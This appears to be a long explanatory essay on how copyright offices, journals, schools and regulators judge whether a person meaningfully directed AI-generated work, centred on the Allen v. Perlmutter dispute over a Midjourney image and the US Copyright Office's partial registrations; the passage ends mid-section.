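# How institutions decide whether a human meaningfully directed AI-generated work

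## The questions institutions ask about AI-generated work

AI-generated work is text, images, code or research results whose content an AI system mainly produced, regardless of what a person contributed. Copyright offices, journals, courts and universities have to decide whether a person did enough to own such work, sign it or earn a grade for it. Human direction is what a person does to shape the work, by setting the goal, instructing the system, choosing among its outputs, editing them or checking them. Human oversight is a separate idea, a person's practical ability to understand, correct, override or stop what an AI system does. Institutions already have rules for judging direction, but it is much less clear whether any of those rules could also be used to measure oversight.

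### How the systems produce work

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define generative AI as AI that learns patterns from existing data and uses them to make something new, such as text, pictures or recordings. A prompt is the input a person submits, such as a question or an image. An AI agent pursues a goal by using tools, creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. A chatbot user may write a prompt for every paragraph, while someone using an agent may write one prompt and come back to a finished document. Among 22 staff at the developer of Atria Dawn, an AI model for research and engineering, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 in early August 2026 to 28.5 four weeks later (*Atria Dawn*, 2026).

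The same prompt can give different outputs. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw near the beginning can change the rest of the text. Setting the "temperature" to 0 makes the software take the most probable token every time, yet outputs still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Gond, Kamath and colleagues, in *LLM-42*, give much the same explanation and describe ways to remove the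 variation, which reduce speed or require rewriting software.

A prompt leaves most of the output unspecified. The US Copyright Office tried a prompt for a picture of a cat. The image had features the prompt asked for, but, according to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, it also had a breed, colouring, pose and facial expression that the prompt never mentioned, and an incongruous human hand. Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says* reports that the Office objects both to the unrequested content and to the variation between runs. Engineering can fix only the variation, and doing so would not settle how much the person decided, because a perfectly repeatable system would still produce the same unrequested hand every time.

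### What a person can contribute

A writer working alone sets the goal, plans, drafts, edits, checks and takes responsibility for the result, so readers rarely need to ask which of these the writer did. When a writer works with an AI system, the writer does some of these things and the system does others.

The Atria Dawn developers collected 769 task records from 56 participants and examined who had proposed each option and who had selected it. In decisions about methods and parameters, the most common pattern, at 55.4%, was for the AI to propose an option and a human to select it. Humans made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and parameters, and in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope. Of 354 substantively revised outputs, the AI revised 75.4% after human feedback, and a human directly edited 19.2%. The figures for choices call for some caution because they rest largely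 on participants' reports about their own work. Someone who compared several methods carefully and someone who accepted the first suggestion with little thought would presumably both count as having selected an option.

In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) relied on conversation logs instead. They used a language model to trace who introduced or influenced each requirement in 638 real exchanges between people and chatbots. Humans accounted for 75–89% of the goal-shaping, depending on the type of task, and the models for 96–99% of the execution. But the models' share of goal-shaping grew as the goals became more specific. They rarely set the overall objective but supplied many of the detailed requirements, and in data analysis they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

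Checking a result does not change where it came from. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in information theory, considers an AI system that supplies a key lemma, a smaller result on which a theorem depends. The lemma remains an AI-assisted contribution even after the human authors verify its proof and its role in the theorem. Similarly, *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026), which grades AI use from correcting grammar up to helping frame an argument, notes that AI may have influenced a text's conceptual structure even if a person rewrites every sentence.

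Taking responsibility for a paper is a separate act from producing it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) includes a statement that its human author supplied the original observation and core hypothesis, directed the research, evaluated the claims and approved the manuscript. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 contributed to the mathematics, literature search and drafting, and produced the simulation code and figures. The human author takes responsibility for all errors. In *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026), OpenAI's Codex drafted substantial portions of the text and helped to design the experiments and interpret the results. The named authors take responsibility for the claims, and they state that preparing the manuscript automatically does not imply co-author approval, which is a separate human step.

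Even a good record of who did what may not settle how to divide the credit. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) describes people who edited images with AI and then saw a heat map of where they had acted. One participant recognised the region marked strongly "human" as the area they had selected with a brush, but questioned the marking and declined to change their account to match it. Another had introduced the idea of a ship but called the result collaborative because the AI had supplied the ship's form.

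### Four questions and who asks them

An institution therefore has to know which contribution it cares about. Institutions mostly ask who originated the content, who is responsible for it, what it shows about the person, and whether the person could have changed or stopped it.

Copyright offices ask who originated the content. The U.S. Copyright Office applies a control test, asking whether a person determined the specific expression in the work and not only the idea behind it. When the Office prepared *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it received more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on whether AI outputs qualify for protection. The vast majority of commenters agreed that material generated wholly by AI does not, but they divided over outputs with some human contribution. A common justification for copyright is that the prospect of exclusive rights encourages people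 to create. Some commenters expected protection to lead to more works, while others feared that a flood of AI output would weaken people's reasons to create.

Journals care more about who answers for the work, because readers build on published results and someone has to investigate when a result looks wrong. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, part of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommendations for medical journals, requires each author to accept accountability for all aspects of the work. It excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. It also requires "substantial contributions" but doesn't specify how much is enough, and it lets authors critically review the text instead of drafting it.

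*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that 88 of 118 open-source project policies on AI require a human in the loop. These projects take code from strangers, and they reason that contributors should review and understand their code and be able to explain it. Courts hold lawyers responsible for what they file because judges rely on it, but in copyright disputes courts ask about the origin of the work.

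Schools and universities treat the work mainly as evidence about the student. People use grades to judge what someone knows or can do, and a flawless essay is poor evidence of that if the student could not have produced or defended it. Kim and colleagues imagine two students. One types every word of an essay, but during twenty turns of dialogue the AI has proposed the central thesis and restructured key paragraphs. The other dictates every goal and constraint across a hundred turns and uses the model as a typist. An instructor who sees only the two essays cannot tell which student wrote which. A journal, however, might accept either text if its author had contributed enough and took responsibility for it.

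Regulators and safety researchers ask whether a person could have changed or stopped what the system did. They are concerned about harm, and some agent actions, such as deleting files or sending messages, are hard to undo. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes human oversight as a control and safety layer, set up deliberately to make harms less frequent and less severe. The European Union's AI Act also gives "human oversight" a legal meaning. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the overseer need not be the person who uses the system. An overseer may therefore contribute nothing to the work. Someone who competently watches a long run and finds no reason to step in has overseen it, even though the output doesn't show it.

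People can also direct work while giving up some of their chances to stop it. Atria Dawn's researchers picked nearly all the goals, but many of them ran agents in modes that skip requests for permission so that long runs would not stall. The phrase "human in the loop" obscures this difference because it has more than one meaning. Bengio and colleagues use it for a person who reviews and approves an automated system's actions before they happen. In many of the open-source policies, it means a contributor who reads the code after the agent has finished and before submitting it.

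### What a measure would need

Institutions can answer all four questions by judging each case individually. An operational measure is more demanding, because it is a rule that turns records into a score on which independent assessors would largely agree. An invented case helps show what such a rule requires. A person gives an agent a 60-word goal, and the agent proposes three plans, from which the person picks one. The agent delivers a 6,000-word research report. The person reads it for 40 minutes, changes 180 words and signs it.

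The rule must first define whether it counts words or decisions. The person changed 3% of the report's words, but also set the goal and chose the plan. If the rule counts decisions, the total depends on how many of the agent's smaller choices the assessor includes. *From Formulation to Articulation* raises the same difficulty for proofs. Calling a theorem "human-proved" or "AI-proved" can hide the one lemma or correction that made the proof work, so the paper recommends that authors describe the principal components separately.

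Assessors also need evidence they can obtain, and the finished text is often a poor source. According to *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026), it may show little or no sign of whether an AI system edited a person's draft or wrote the whole text from a brief specification. The other sources are disclosure, in which the person states that they used AI and sometimes what for, and process evidence, which consists of records of how the work was made, such as prompts, drafts, version history or screen recordings. Honest disclosures can be wrong. When Kim and colleagues showed ten people an analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what shifted by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. Process evidence has gaps. In the invented case, a version history would show the 180 words, and software might log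 40 minutes with the document open, but neither would show which claims the person checked.

A scoring rule then has to assign a weight to each recorded act, for instance by settling whether picking one of three plans counts for more than rewriting a paragraph. Few such rules exist for the oversight of agents. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, cites interviews with 17 experienced developers that identified four kinds of oversight work: control set in advance, joint planning, monitoring in real time and review afterwards. The review compiles a longer list of relevant behaviours from existing work, but finds that this work has not validated the list as a measure of individual competence or established how to score each behaviour.

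Different assessors should reach the same score from the same records. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a human check of ratings on a five-level scale of how much people had delegated to AI. The ratings matched exactly in 50% of cases and never differed by more than one level. Weighted kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. That may be good enough for research, but it is more worrying if one level separates a pass from a fail. Agreement was higher for codes that covered four phases of the work separately (planning, implementation, review and outcome), at 91.2% with an unweighted kappa of 0.84, so breaking a broad judgement into narrower ones may help.

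Assessors can agree on a measurement and still be measuring the wrong thing. Any two of them would find that the person changed 180 words, but their agreement would not make changed words a sign of oversight. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the established term "construct validity" for whether an instrument captures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) distinguishes this from whether a procedure correctly carries out a given definition, which is all that a careful word count can show. One way to test whether scores reflect oversight is to compare them with an outside criterion, such as whether people who score high catch more errors planted in a report.

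Time and money limit how far institutions can pursue these questions. An assessor who replayed the agent's whole run might spend longer on the report than the person who signed it, and few journals or universities could do that for every submission. Language models can apply a definition to thousands of records cheaply, but *The Measurement Revolution?* warns that their errors are unlikely to be random and will carry over into any conclusion based on the scores.

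A measure of human direction must also be hard to cheat. If it counts edits, a person can swap words for synonyms. If it counts reading time, they can leave the document open without reading it, and if it counts prompts, they can split one instruction into twenty. People have more reason to cheat when ownership, publication or a grade depends on the score, and they can also have an agent write fake earlier drafts.

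## The US Copyright Office and an image made with 624 prompts

In 2022, Jason Allen made a picture called *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, a program that generates images from text. It won the digital art category at that year's Colorado State Fair. Allen says he entered prompts at least 624 times to arrive at the first version. The US Copyright Office refused to register the whole picture as his, so he sued the Office and its director, Shira Perlmutter, in federal court in Colorado. The number of prompts is central to the case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The Office accepts Allen's count but denies that the prompts made him the author of what Midjourney produced.

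### The application and the refusals

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history, though only from the government's side. Allen applied on 21 September 2022, naming himself as the sole author and not mentioning AI. But the picture had attracted national press coverage, and the Office learned that he had used Midjourney. The examiner asked him how he had used it and exactly what he had typed.

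Allen said that Midjourney returned a grid of four candidate images for each prompt, which makes at least 2,496 images. He then picked one and used the program's "variations" feature, which generates four new images similar in style and composition. He accepted one of these, enlarged it with Midjourney's upscaler, used Photoshop to fix flaws and adjust cosmetic details, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI, a program that increases an image's resolution.

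He would not hand over the prompts, citing confidentiality, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Instead, he told the examiner in general terms that they covered the subject, type of scene, genre, tone, degree of realism, use of colour, composition, and style or era. He also told the Office that revealing the prompts could be like explaining a magic trick, which "seems far less impressive" once people know how it works.

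The examiner then said the Office would consider registering Allen's Photoshop work, which had added "new creative authorship", if he disclaimed the Midjourney image by stating on the form that his claim did not cover it. Allen declined and the Office refused the application. *A ‘Slippery Business’* (Battat, 2026), a student note in the *Connecticut Law Review*, dates Allen's two requests for reconsideration to January and July 2023. The Office's Review Board issued the final refusal on 5 September 2023, finding that Allen's only contribution to the Midjourney image was the prompt that produced it.

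Allen sued a year later. According to Artificial Inventor's *Allen v Perlmutter*, he asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on 25 August 2025, and the law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him on 3 September. The government opposed Allen's motion and filed its own on 16 January 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), dated 28 May, describes the case as still pending.

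The dispute is narrower than the headlines suggest. The Office agrees that a person can own what they add to an AI image, and it thinks Allen could probably have registered his edits. It didn't have to determine what share of the picture he made, because its rules require a disclaimer whenever a work contains more than a trivial amount of material that the applicant did not create. The Midjourney image's subjects, poses, composition and lighting are nearly unchanged in the final picture.

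### The legal background

American copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested this by naming software he called the "Creativity Machine" as the author of a picture. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a machine cannot be an author under the Copyright Act. The court cited, among other reasons, provisions that make little sense for a machine, such as those under which copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

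*Thaler* doesn't settle Allen's case. Thaler had told the Office that his software made the picture autonomously, so the court did not have to decide how much human involvement would have been enough.

Allen's case depends more on the line between an idea and its expression. Copyright protects only expression, so someone who paints an opera in space owns the particular figures, costumes and light in that painting, but not the idea of a space opera. In a 1989 case about a commissioned sculpture, the Supreme Court described the author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression".

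Lower courts have applied that line to people who get others to do the work. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, a woman told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data. The court held that she was not an author, because she had only described the program her employer wanted. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes*, the court also ruled against a builder who had supplied a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. But in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, the court sided with a man who had hired a printer to combine a series of maps into one. He had directed the job in specific detail, and the printer's part was "rote or mechanical transcription". So a person can be the author of something that somebody else physically made, provided the maker makes no expressive choices.

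Both sides also rely on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, an 1884 case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde. A company that had copied the photograph argued that the picture was the product of a machine and had no author. The Supreme Court disagreed because Napoleon Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and evoked the expression on Wilde's face. Later courts have read the decision as covering only what the photographer decided. One held that a photographer could not claim originality in the subject's face, torso and hands.

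### How the control test works

The Office set out its control test most fully in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), published sixteen months after the final refusal. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author of the output. Battat points out that the report is not law, but the government's brief uses much of the same reasoning.

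The Office begins by treating a prompt as an instruction. An art collector can tell a painter what to paint, look at several attempts and accept one, but the painter is still the author. The Office thinks someone who prompts an AI system is in a similar position. Their position is worse in one respect, because they can't see how the system turns the prompt into a picture, while someone who hires an artist can oversee and understand what the artist contributes.

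Next the Office compares what the user specified with the output. In the Office's cat picture, Google's Gemini added the unrequested human hand and left out the "highly detailed wood" that the prompt specified. The brief adds examples from Midjourney, which someone had asked for a happy white bunny with low ears against a rainbow background. Several of the four bunnies it produced had upright ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy.

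Midjourney's user guide supports the Office on this point. It recommended short, simple sentences and warned that a prompt for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. It also said that "anything you leave out will be randomized".

None of these prompts was Allen's, and his may have been much more detailed. The Office replies that no written description could cover everything in so complex an image. Allen never claimed to have specified the number of people, the types or colours of the dresses, or where the light came from. The Office's inference is reasonable and enough to show that Midjourney supplied some of the expression, but only the prompts themselves could have narrowed down how much.

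The Office then notes that the same prompt can produce different images. It reran the cat prompt and got a very different cat in a stormy setting. Its brief describes twelve Midjourney images from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All show a green ceramic pitcher shaped like an owl, but the pitcher's exact shape, the shade of green and the colour of the owl's eyes differ. The Office argues that if one prompt can produce all these images, the person who wrote it did not decide the details of any one of them.

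The Office thinks revising the prompt many times makes no difference. It compares this to "re-rolling" dice, because each new prompt gives the user more images to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them.

In *Feist v. Rural Telephone*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that hard work alone, the "sweat of the brow", does not earn copyright. Allen's 624 prompts therefore do not support his claim by themselves. The Office even treats the number as evidence against him, reasoning that he would not have needed hundreds of attempts if the prompts had determined the image.

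That last argument is weaker than it looks. Painters also make many studies before a finished work, and nobody concludes that they lack control. Allen could have made so many attempts because he was steering towards an image he had in mind or because he was waiting for a lucky one, and we can't tell which from the total. We might be able to tell from the prompts and image grids in order. If he changed one thing at a time and the images followed, that would show he was steering. If the images jumped around until he saw something he liked, the process would look much more like chance.

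### Can a person adopt what the machine made?

Allen also argues that he did not need to specify every detail, because an artist can select an unplanned result and adopt it. Lawyers call this authorship by adoption. It goes back to *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts*, a 1951 case about engravings copied from old paintings. The court suggested that if a copyist's bad eyesight, or a start at a clap of thunder, accidentally produced a variation, the copyist could adopt the variation and copyright it.

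In its brief, the Office answers that a later court has described the passage as dictum, a remark that was not necessary to the decision and so does not bind other courts. More importantly, the Office argues, the copyist still made the slip by hand. It reads the case as allowing people to claim their own accidents, which would not cover an image that Midjourney generated from random noise and a trained model.

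Daniel Gervais, a law professor who sent comments to the Office for its report, imagines wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance, walking into a gallery and finding one. The picture matches his idea, but he did not create it. Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, whose article the Office also cites, add that adoption would in effect give people rights in ideas, because somebody with only an idea could wait for a machine to express it and then become the author by accepting the result. Allen concedes that choosing a shell on the beach may not make a person its owner.

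The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association, however, told the Office that someone who keeps prompting until the output is right is like a painter who keeps dabbing paint on a canvas until it matches the picture in their head. But a new Midjourney prompt produced four new pictures, while a dab of paint changes only part of the canvas.

Allen falls somewhere between the painter and the gallery visitor. The visitor's choice doesn't affect what hangs in the next room, but Allen says he used each set of images to decide what to write next. When he used the variations feature, the program also based the next four images on the one he had picked. This doesn't fit well with the brief's statement that at each stage he could only accept an entire image or reject it and try again. The Office could answer that the composition he carried forward was Midjourney's. That seems right, but the last stage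 was still not quite the same as trying again at random.

### Allen's claim that he was steering

Allen rejects the dice comparison. *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the copyright blog Illusion of More, summarises his argument that the prompts were deliberate steps towards an image he already had in mind. In his complaint, which Battat describes, he compares himself to a film director working with a cameraman. He says he reviewed each set of images to see which instructions had worked, then rephrased, added or removed some. Over hundreds of rounds he learned how Midjourney responded to language and developed a "writing technique" for getting what he wanted.

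According to the U.S. Copyright Office, nothing in the record indicates that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. But Allen remembered them. Someone who has watched a program respond hundreds of times may well write a better prompt than a beginner, so repeated prompting may differ from rolling dice, where practice doesn't help.

The Office responds that prompting, however skilled, is still giving instructions. A tone or a period style is an idea that thousands of different pictures could express, and Allen's list of what his prompts covered is mostly made up of such ideas. The brief also cites his own motion against him, quoting his statement that he had "refined this idea over 600 times".

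Allen also appeals to photography. Sarony used a machine and was still an author, so Allen argues that using a machine and not physically creating the image shouldn't count against him. The Office agrees with both points, but says they don't help him. Sarony was an author because he decided what would appear in the photograph, and the Office finds no comparable decisions in Allen's account. Telling Midjourney to use a certain composition is quite different from placing Oscar Wilde in front of a camera, because Sarony could see the pose and correct it before he took the picture.

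Allen's remaining arguments are weaker. He says that the standard for originality is low and that a picture that won a state art competition must meet it. The Office objected that the creativity in the Midjourney image was not his, not that the picture lacked creativity. He also told the Review Board that listing every tool and how much each contributed would burden artists. The Office replied that it wants only a brief statement, without a list of tools or proportions.

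### Would a more detailed prompt be enough?

Because Allen kept his prompts secret, his case is a poor test of what a very detailed prompt could achieve. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, wrote in comments quoted in the U.S. Copyright Office's report that "sophisticated prompts that specify details of an image" should be sufficient for human authorship. In their view, a person is the author when the instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect that person's original conception of the work.

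The Office agrees that a highly detailed prompt could contain the expressive elements a user wants, but it maintains that such prompts do not yet control how the system processes those elements when generating the output.

The disagreement is partly about facts. The professors' claim covers only outputs that reflect what the person had in mind, and the Office thinks current systems follow prompts too loosely to produce such outputs reliably. Software that follows prompts more closely could resolve that part of the disagreement.

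The professors and the Office also seem to differ over what a person has to control. If a prompt specified forty details of a scene, down to the position of each figure and the fall of the light, and the image contained all forty, the professors' view would give the writer a strong claim, because the details came from the writer and appear in the picture. The Office could still object that the writer had no control over how the system got from the words to the image. That would be a demanding rule, since few photographers could explain how a camera's sensor and software turn light into a file, and the decision in *Sarony* rested on the choices visible in the photograph.

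A better reply for the Office is that the prompts are text and the result is a picture. Even forty details leave most of a picture open, because words like "a tall woman in a red dress" fit a huge number of different women and dresses. The Kernochan Center for Law, Media and the Arts at Columbia Law School told the Office that a written description would need "an extremely high degree of precision" to support a copyright in a picture. The Office does protect a user's own drawing when it is fed into an AI system and remains visible in the result. Unlike a written description, a drawing already contains particular lines and shapes.

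This reply still allows a partial claim. If the user wrote the forty details and the system supplied the rest, the user might own only the selection and arrangement of those forty. Allen similarly argues that at least some of the picture reflects his creative decisions. But he asked to register all of it, and he withheld the evidence that could have shown which parts reflected those decisions.

### Control and predictability

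The Office says the issue is the degree of human control, not predictability. It was replying to commenters, including Samuelson and her colleagues, who had compared AI users to Jackson Pollock or to nature photographers who leave a camera running. Pollock did not know exactly where each drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours, the number of layers, the depth of texture and the placement of each addition, and he carried out those choices with his own body. A nature photographer can't know when an animal will walk into the frame, but chooses the location, angle, speed and exposure. The Office regards the results as human works even though chance played a part.

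Yet much of the Office's evidence is about unpredictability. It cites the different cat pictures that one prompt produced, Midjourney's warnings that results may surprise the user, and the "black box" inside AI models, whose behaviour even specialists struggle to predict. This evidence is not obviously relevant if predictability is not the issue.

Midjourney's users can test the claim by removing almost all of the unpredictability. The program starts each image from random visual noise, like the static on an old television, and a number called a seed determines which noise it uses. The Office notes in its report that someone who sets the seed to, say, 123 and repeats a prompt gets nearly identical images. As with the cat's hand, getting the same feature every time would not mean that the user had chosen it.

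Fixed seeds therefore support the Office's distinction. They also show that variation is not itself the reason a user lacks control. Variation is better understood as a way to find out what the prompt left open. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" specified a green ceramic owl but not its eyes, which differ across the twelve images. The Office makes roughly this point in its brief, where it argues that randomness does not bar registration and simply illustrates how much of the expression comes from Midjourney.

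If a feature of the image changes while the prompt stays the same, it can't have come from the prompt alone. A feature that stays the same is harder to attribute, because it might have come from the prompt or from the model's tendencies. To find out which, someone would have to change the prompt and see whether the corresponding part of the picture changed with it. The Office could not try this with Allen's prompts because it did not have them.

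Comparing runs of a single prompt also tests only part of Allen's claim, which is about the control he exercised across hundreds of prompts. A fairer experiment might be to have him start again with the same image in mind and see whether he produced a similar picture. If he did, that would be fairly good evidence that he had guided the output, although the Office might still say that he had only guided it towards an idea.

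Control also seems to require predictability in a more limited sense, which is that people have some idea of what difference their choices will make. Pollock could not foresee every drip, but he had a good idea of what would happen if he used more paint or moved his arm differently. A photographer knows that a longer exposure lets in more light. The user who types "no cake" and gets a cake has lost control in this sense, because the instruction had the opposite of its intended effect.

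The Kernochan Center took a position close to this view in its comments. It accepted that some randomness does not rule out authorship, but said that the person must be able to "constrain or channel" what the program does. So the Office is right that an author need not foresee the whole result, but goes too far if it means that predictability is irrelevant. Allen claimed this more limited kind of foresight when he said he had learned how Midjourney responded to his wording. His claim may be true, but neither the Office nor a court can check it without the prompts and the resulting images.

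### Newer tools and the limits of the case

In a footnote to its brief, the Office limits its conclusions to particular technology, setting aside models released in early 2025 that let people edit an image step by step in plain English. The Office says Allen's version of Midjourney gave him a new image with each prompt. With a newer model, a person can ask for a red dress to be made blue and keep most of the rest of the picture, which is closer to how a painter works on a canvas.

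The control test would still leave hard questions. The model chooses the shade of blue and how the light falls on it, unless the person specifies those too. After a hundred such edits, a person might have decided most of what a viewer would notice, or might have changed a hundred small things in a picture the model had composed. Counting the edits would not distinguish these cases, just as counting prompts does not settle Allen's.

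The Office acknowledges in its report that better tools could give people enough control to count as authors, but it also warns that progress could reduce their control. Some systems rewrite a prompt before they use it. ChatGPT, for instance, can expand a short request into a long, detailed prompt for DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator. The image may then follow a detailed description of which the person wrote only a few words. An assessor who saw only the expanded prompt could easily give the person too much credit.

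It is also unclear how much control the Office would require. *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office's short summary of the report, says that a human must have determined "sufficient expressive elements", which sounds like a matter of degree. But for a hypothetical future system that gives users enough control through prompts, the report applies the standard from the map case, under which the machine's contribution would have to be rote or mechanical. A person could determine many elements of an image and still not meet that standard. The Office decides case by case and gives no number or scale for either standard.

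Allen's lawsuit may not resolve this. The Office argues that the court may consider only the record the Office had when it made its decision, in which case producing his prompts now would not help Allen. Battat thinks that whoever decides the facts would need to hear Allen explain what he had in mind and judge whether to believe him.

They also disagree about how far the court should defer to the Office. Until 2024, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* the Supreme Court told them to interpret the law themselves. The Office says it merely applied a settled standard to the facts, so the court should overturn its decision only if it was arbitrary or lacked substantial evidence. Battat argues that what a person did is a question of fact, but whether it was enough for authorship is mostly a question of law, which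 judges should decide. Otherwise, he warns, two people who worked in nearly the same way could get opposite answers from different examiners or juries.

The court could also avoid the harder question. The Office says that Allen's motion barely mentions the disclaimer requirement, and it asks the court to treat his silence as a concession that he had to disclaim anything substantial that he did not create. Even if Allen wins, he might not get a certificate, because the Office maintains that a court can only tell it to reconsider a work, not order it to register one. The picture would then go back to the Office, which has already refused it three times.

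## AI images the US Copyright Office registered in part

Applicants who, unlike Jason Allen, agree to disclaim the AI material usually get a registration that covers only their own contributions. The Office had granted about 100 of these registrations in 2023 by December of that year, and hundreds in total by January 2025.

### Disclaiming the machine's part

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires applicants to disclose AI-generated content and briefly describe what a human contributed. On the form's "Limitation of Claim" screen, applicants list the excluded material on one side and the new human material on the other. A phrase as short as "artwork generated by artificial intelligence" is enough to describe the excluded material. Applicants have long used the same screen to exclude other material they can't claim, such as code from an earlier version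 of a program.

Applicants have to disclose AI content only if it is "more than de minimis", meaning more than trivial. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), the transcript of a public webinar, two officials explain the test, which is whether the AI material alone would be original enough for copyright if a human had made it. One of the officials, Erik Bertin, gives the example of a picture in which he drew a car and a deer and AI generated the forest around them. He would have to disclose the forest, because a person who had drawn it could have claimed copyright in it. If he drew all three and used AI only to sharpen the picture or turn the background from green to blue, he would normally have nothing to disclose.

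Bertin would have to disclose the forest whether it filled a tenth of the picture or most of it, because this threshold doesn't depend on percentages. The threshold also applies whether or not the tool is sold as an AI product. An artist remains the author of ordinary Photoshop edits, but the Office analyses edits made with Photoshop's AI features like any other AI output.

Some applicants can avoid the question by registering their own work before AI changes it. If a novelist writes a book in Spanish and has AI translate it into English, Copyright Office officials recommend registering the Spanish text. Anyone who copies the English translation without permission will infringe the copyright in the Spanish text.

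### Owning an arrangement without owning its parts

A person can also contribute by choosing and arranging things that others made. The editor of an anthology may own the choice and order of the poems without owning any of the poems. US law calls such a work a compilation and protects its "selection, coordination, and arrangement" if they are creative enough. In a 1997 case about a book said to contain the words of spiritual beings, a federal appeals court held that only human selection and arrangement of the revelations could earn copyright. The Office generally won't register a compilation of only two or three elements.

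The US Copyright Office registered part of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by the artist Kristina Kashtanova, who wrote the text and generated the images with Midjourney. The application did not mention AI, and the Office at first registered the whole book. Kashtanova then announced on social media that the Office had registered the AI artwork. The Office asked for more information, and in February 2023 it cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one that covers the text and the selection, coordination and arrangement of text and images, but none of the individual images.

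According to Creative Commons' *Zarya of the Dawn* (2023), Kashtanova described using "hundreds or thousands" of prompts and editing some of the resulting images, but the Office still found too little human involvement in them. Copying one picture from the book would probably not infringe Kashtanova's copyright, but copying whole pages would also take the text and layout.

### A Single Piece of American Cheese

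A comic's pages show how the author arranged the pictures. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI image company Invoke, tried to get copyright protection for the arrangement of a single image. *Cheese and AI*, a post on Patry's copyright blog, describes how Keirsey made it. The first prompt asked for fractured glass, faces in the facets and "spaghetti noodle hair", among other things. The program generated three images, and Keirsey picked one, placed it on a digital canvas and enlarged it.

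Keirsey then used inpainting, in which the user marks a region of an image and gives the program a prompt and some settings, and the program redraws only that region. He did this more than 35 times in about ten minutes, refining what was there and adding a third eye, melting cheese, an upper body and internal organs.

The Office refused to register the picture in August 2024 for lack of human authorship. Invoke replied with a time-lapse video of the picture being made and an explanation of Keirsey's part in it, according to CNET reporting quoted on law professor Edward Lee's blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The Office registered the picture on 30 January 2025. In its letter to Keirsey, quoted by Winshel in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*, the Office found enough human authorship in the "selection, arrangement, and coordination of the AI-generated material".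 The Office also mentioned Invoke's comparison of the picture to a collage, in which an artist makes something original out of other people's images.

Invoke (2025) says the registered claim covered only how Keirsey combined the inpainted pieces, not the pieces themselves. A reader of Lee's blog found this slightly absurd because it treats placing the cheese on the head as human artistry but leaves the cheese itself unprotected.

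Invoke wanted to find the least a person could do and still get a registration. Patry thought the changes were slight, and Winshel says the final image is not markedly different from the first. However, the ten minutes shouldn't count against Keirsey. If the labour of 624 prompts doesn't help Allen's claim to copyright, there is no obvious reason why working quickly should weaken someone's claim.

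Patry says the Office changed its mind because Invoke could demonstrate the choices Keirsey had made. That is the most natural reading, because the Office had new evidence about the same picture. But Invoke also sent an explanation with the video, and the Office was finishing its report on AI and copyright, which came out the same month and discusses region editing favourably. The video may have mattered most because it showed a kind of contribution that the Office had by then decided to recognise.

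### Is prompting by region still prompting?

In that report, the U.S. Copyright Office gives an example from Midjourney's website. A user generates a picture of a meadow trail, draws around part of it and changes the prompt from "trail" to "stream". The Office thinks that, unlike "prompts alone", such tools can let the user control which elements appear and where.

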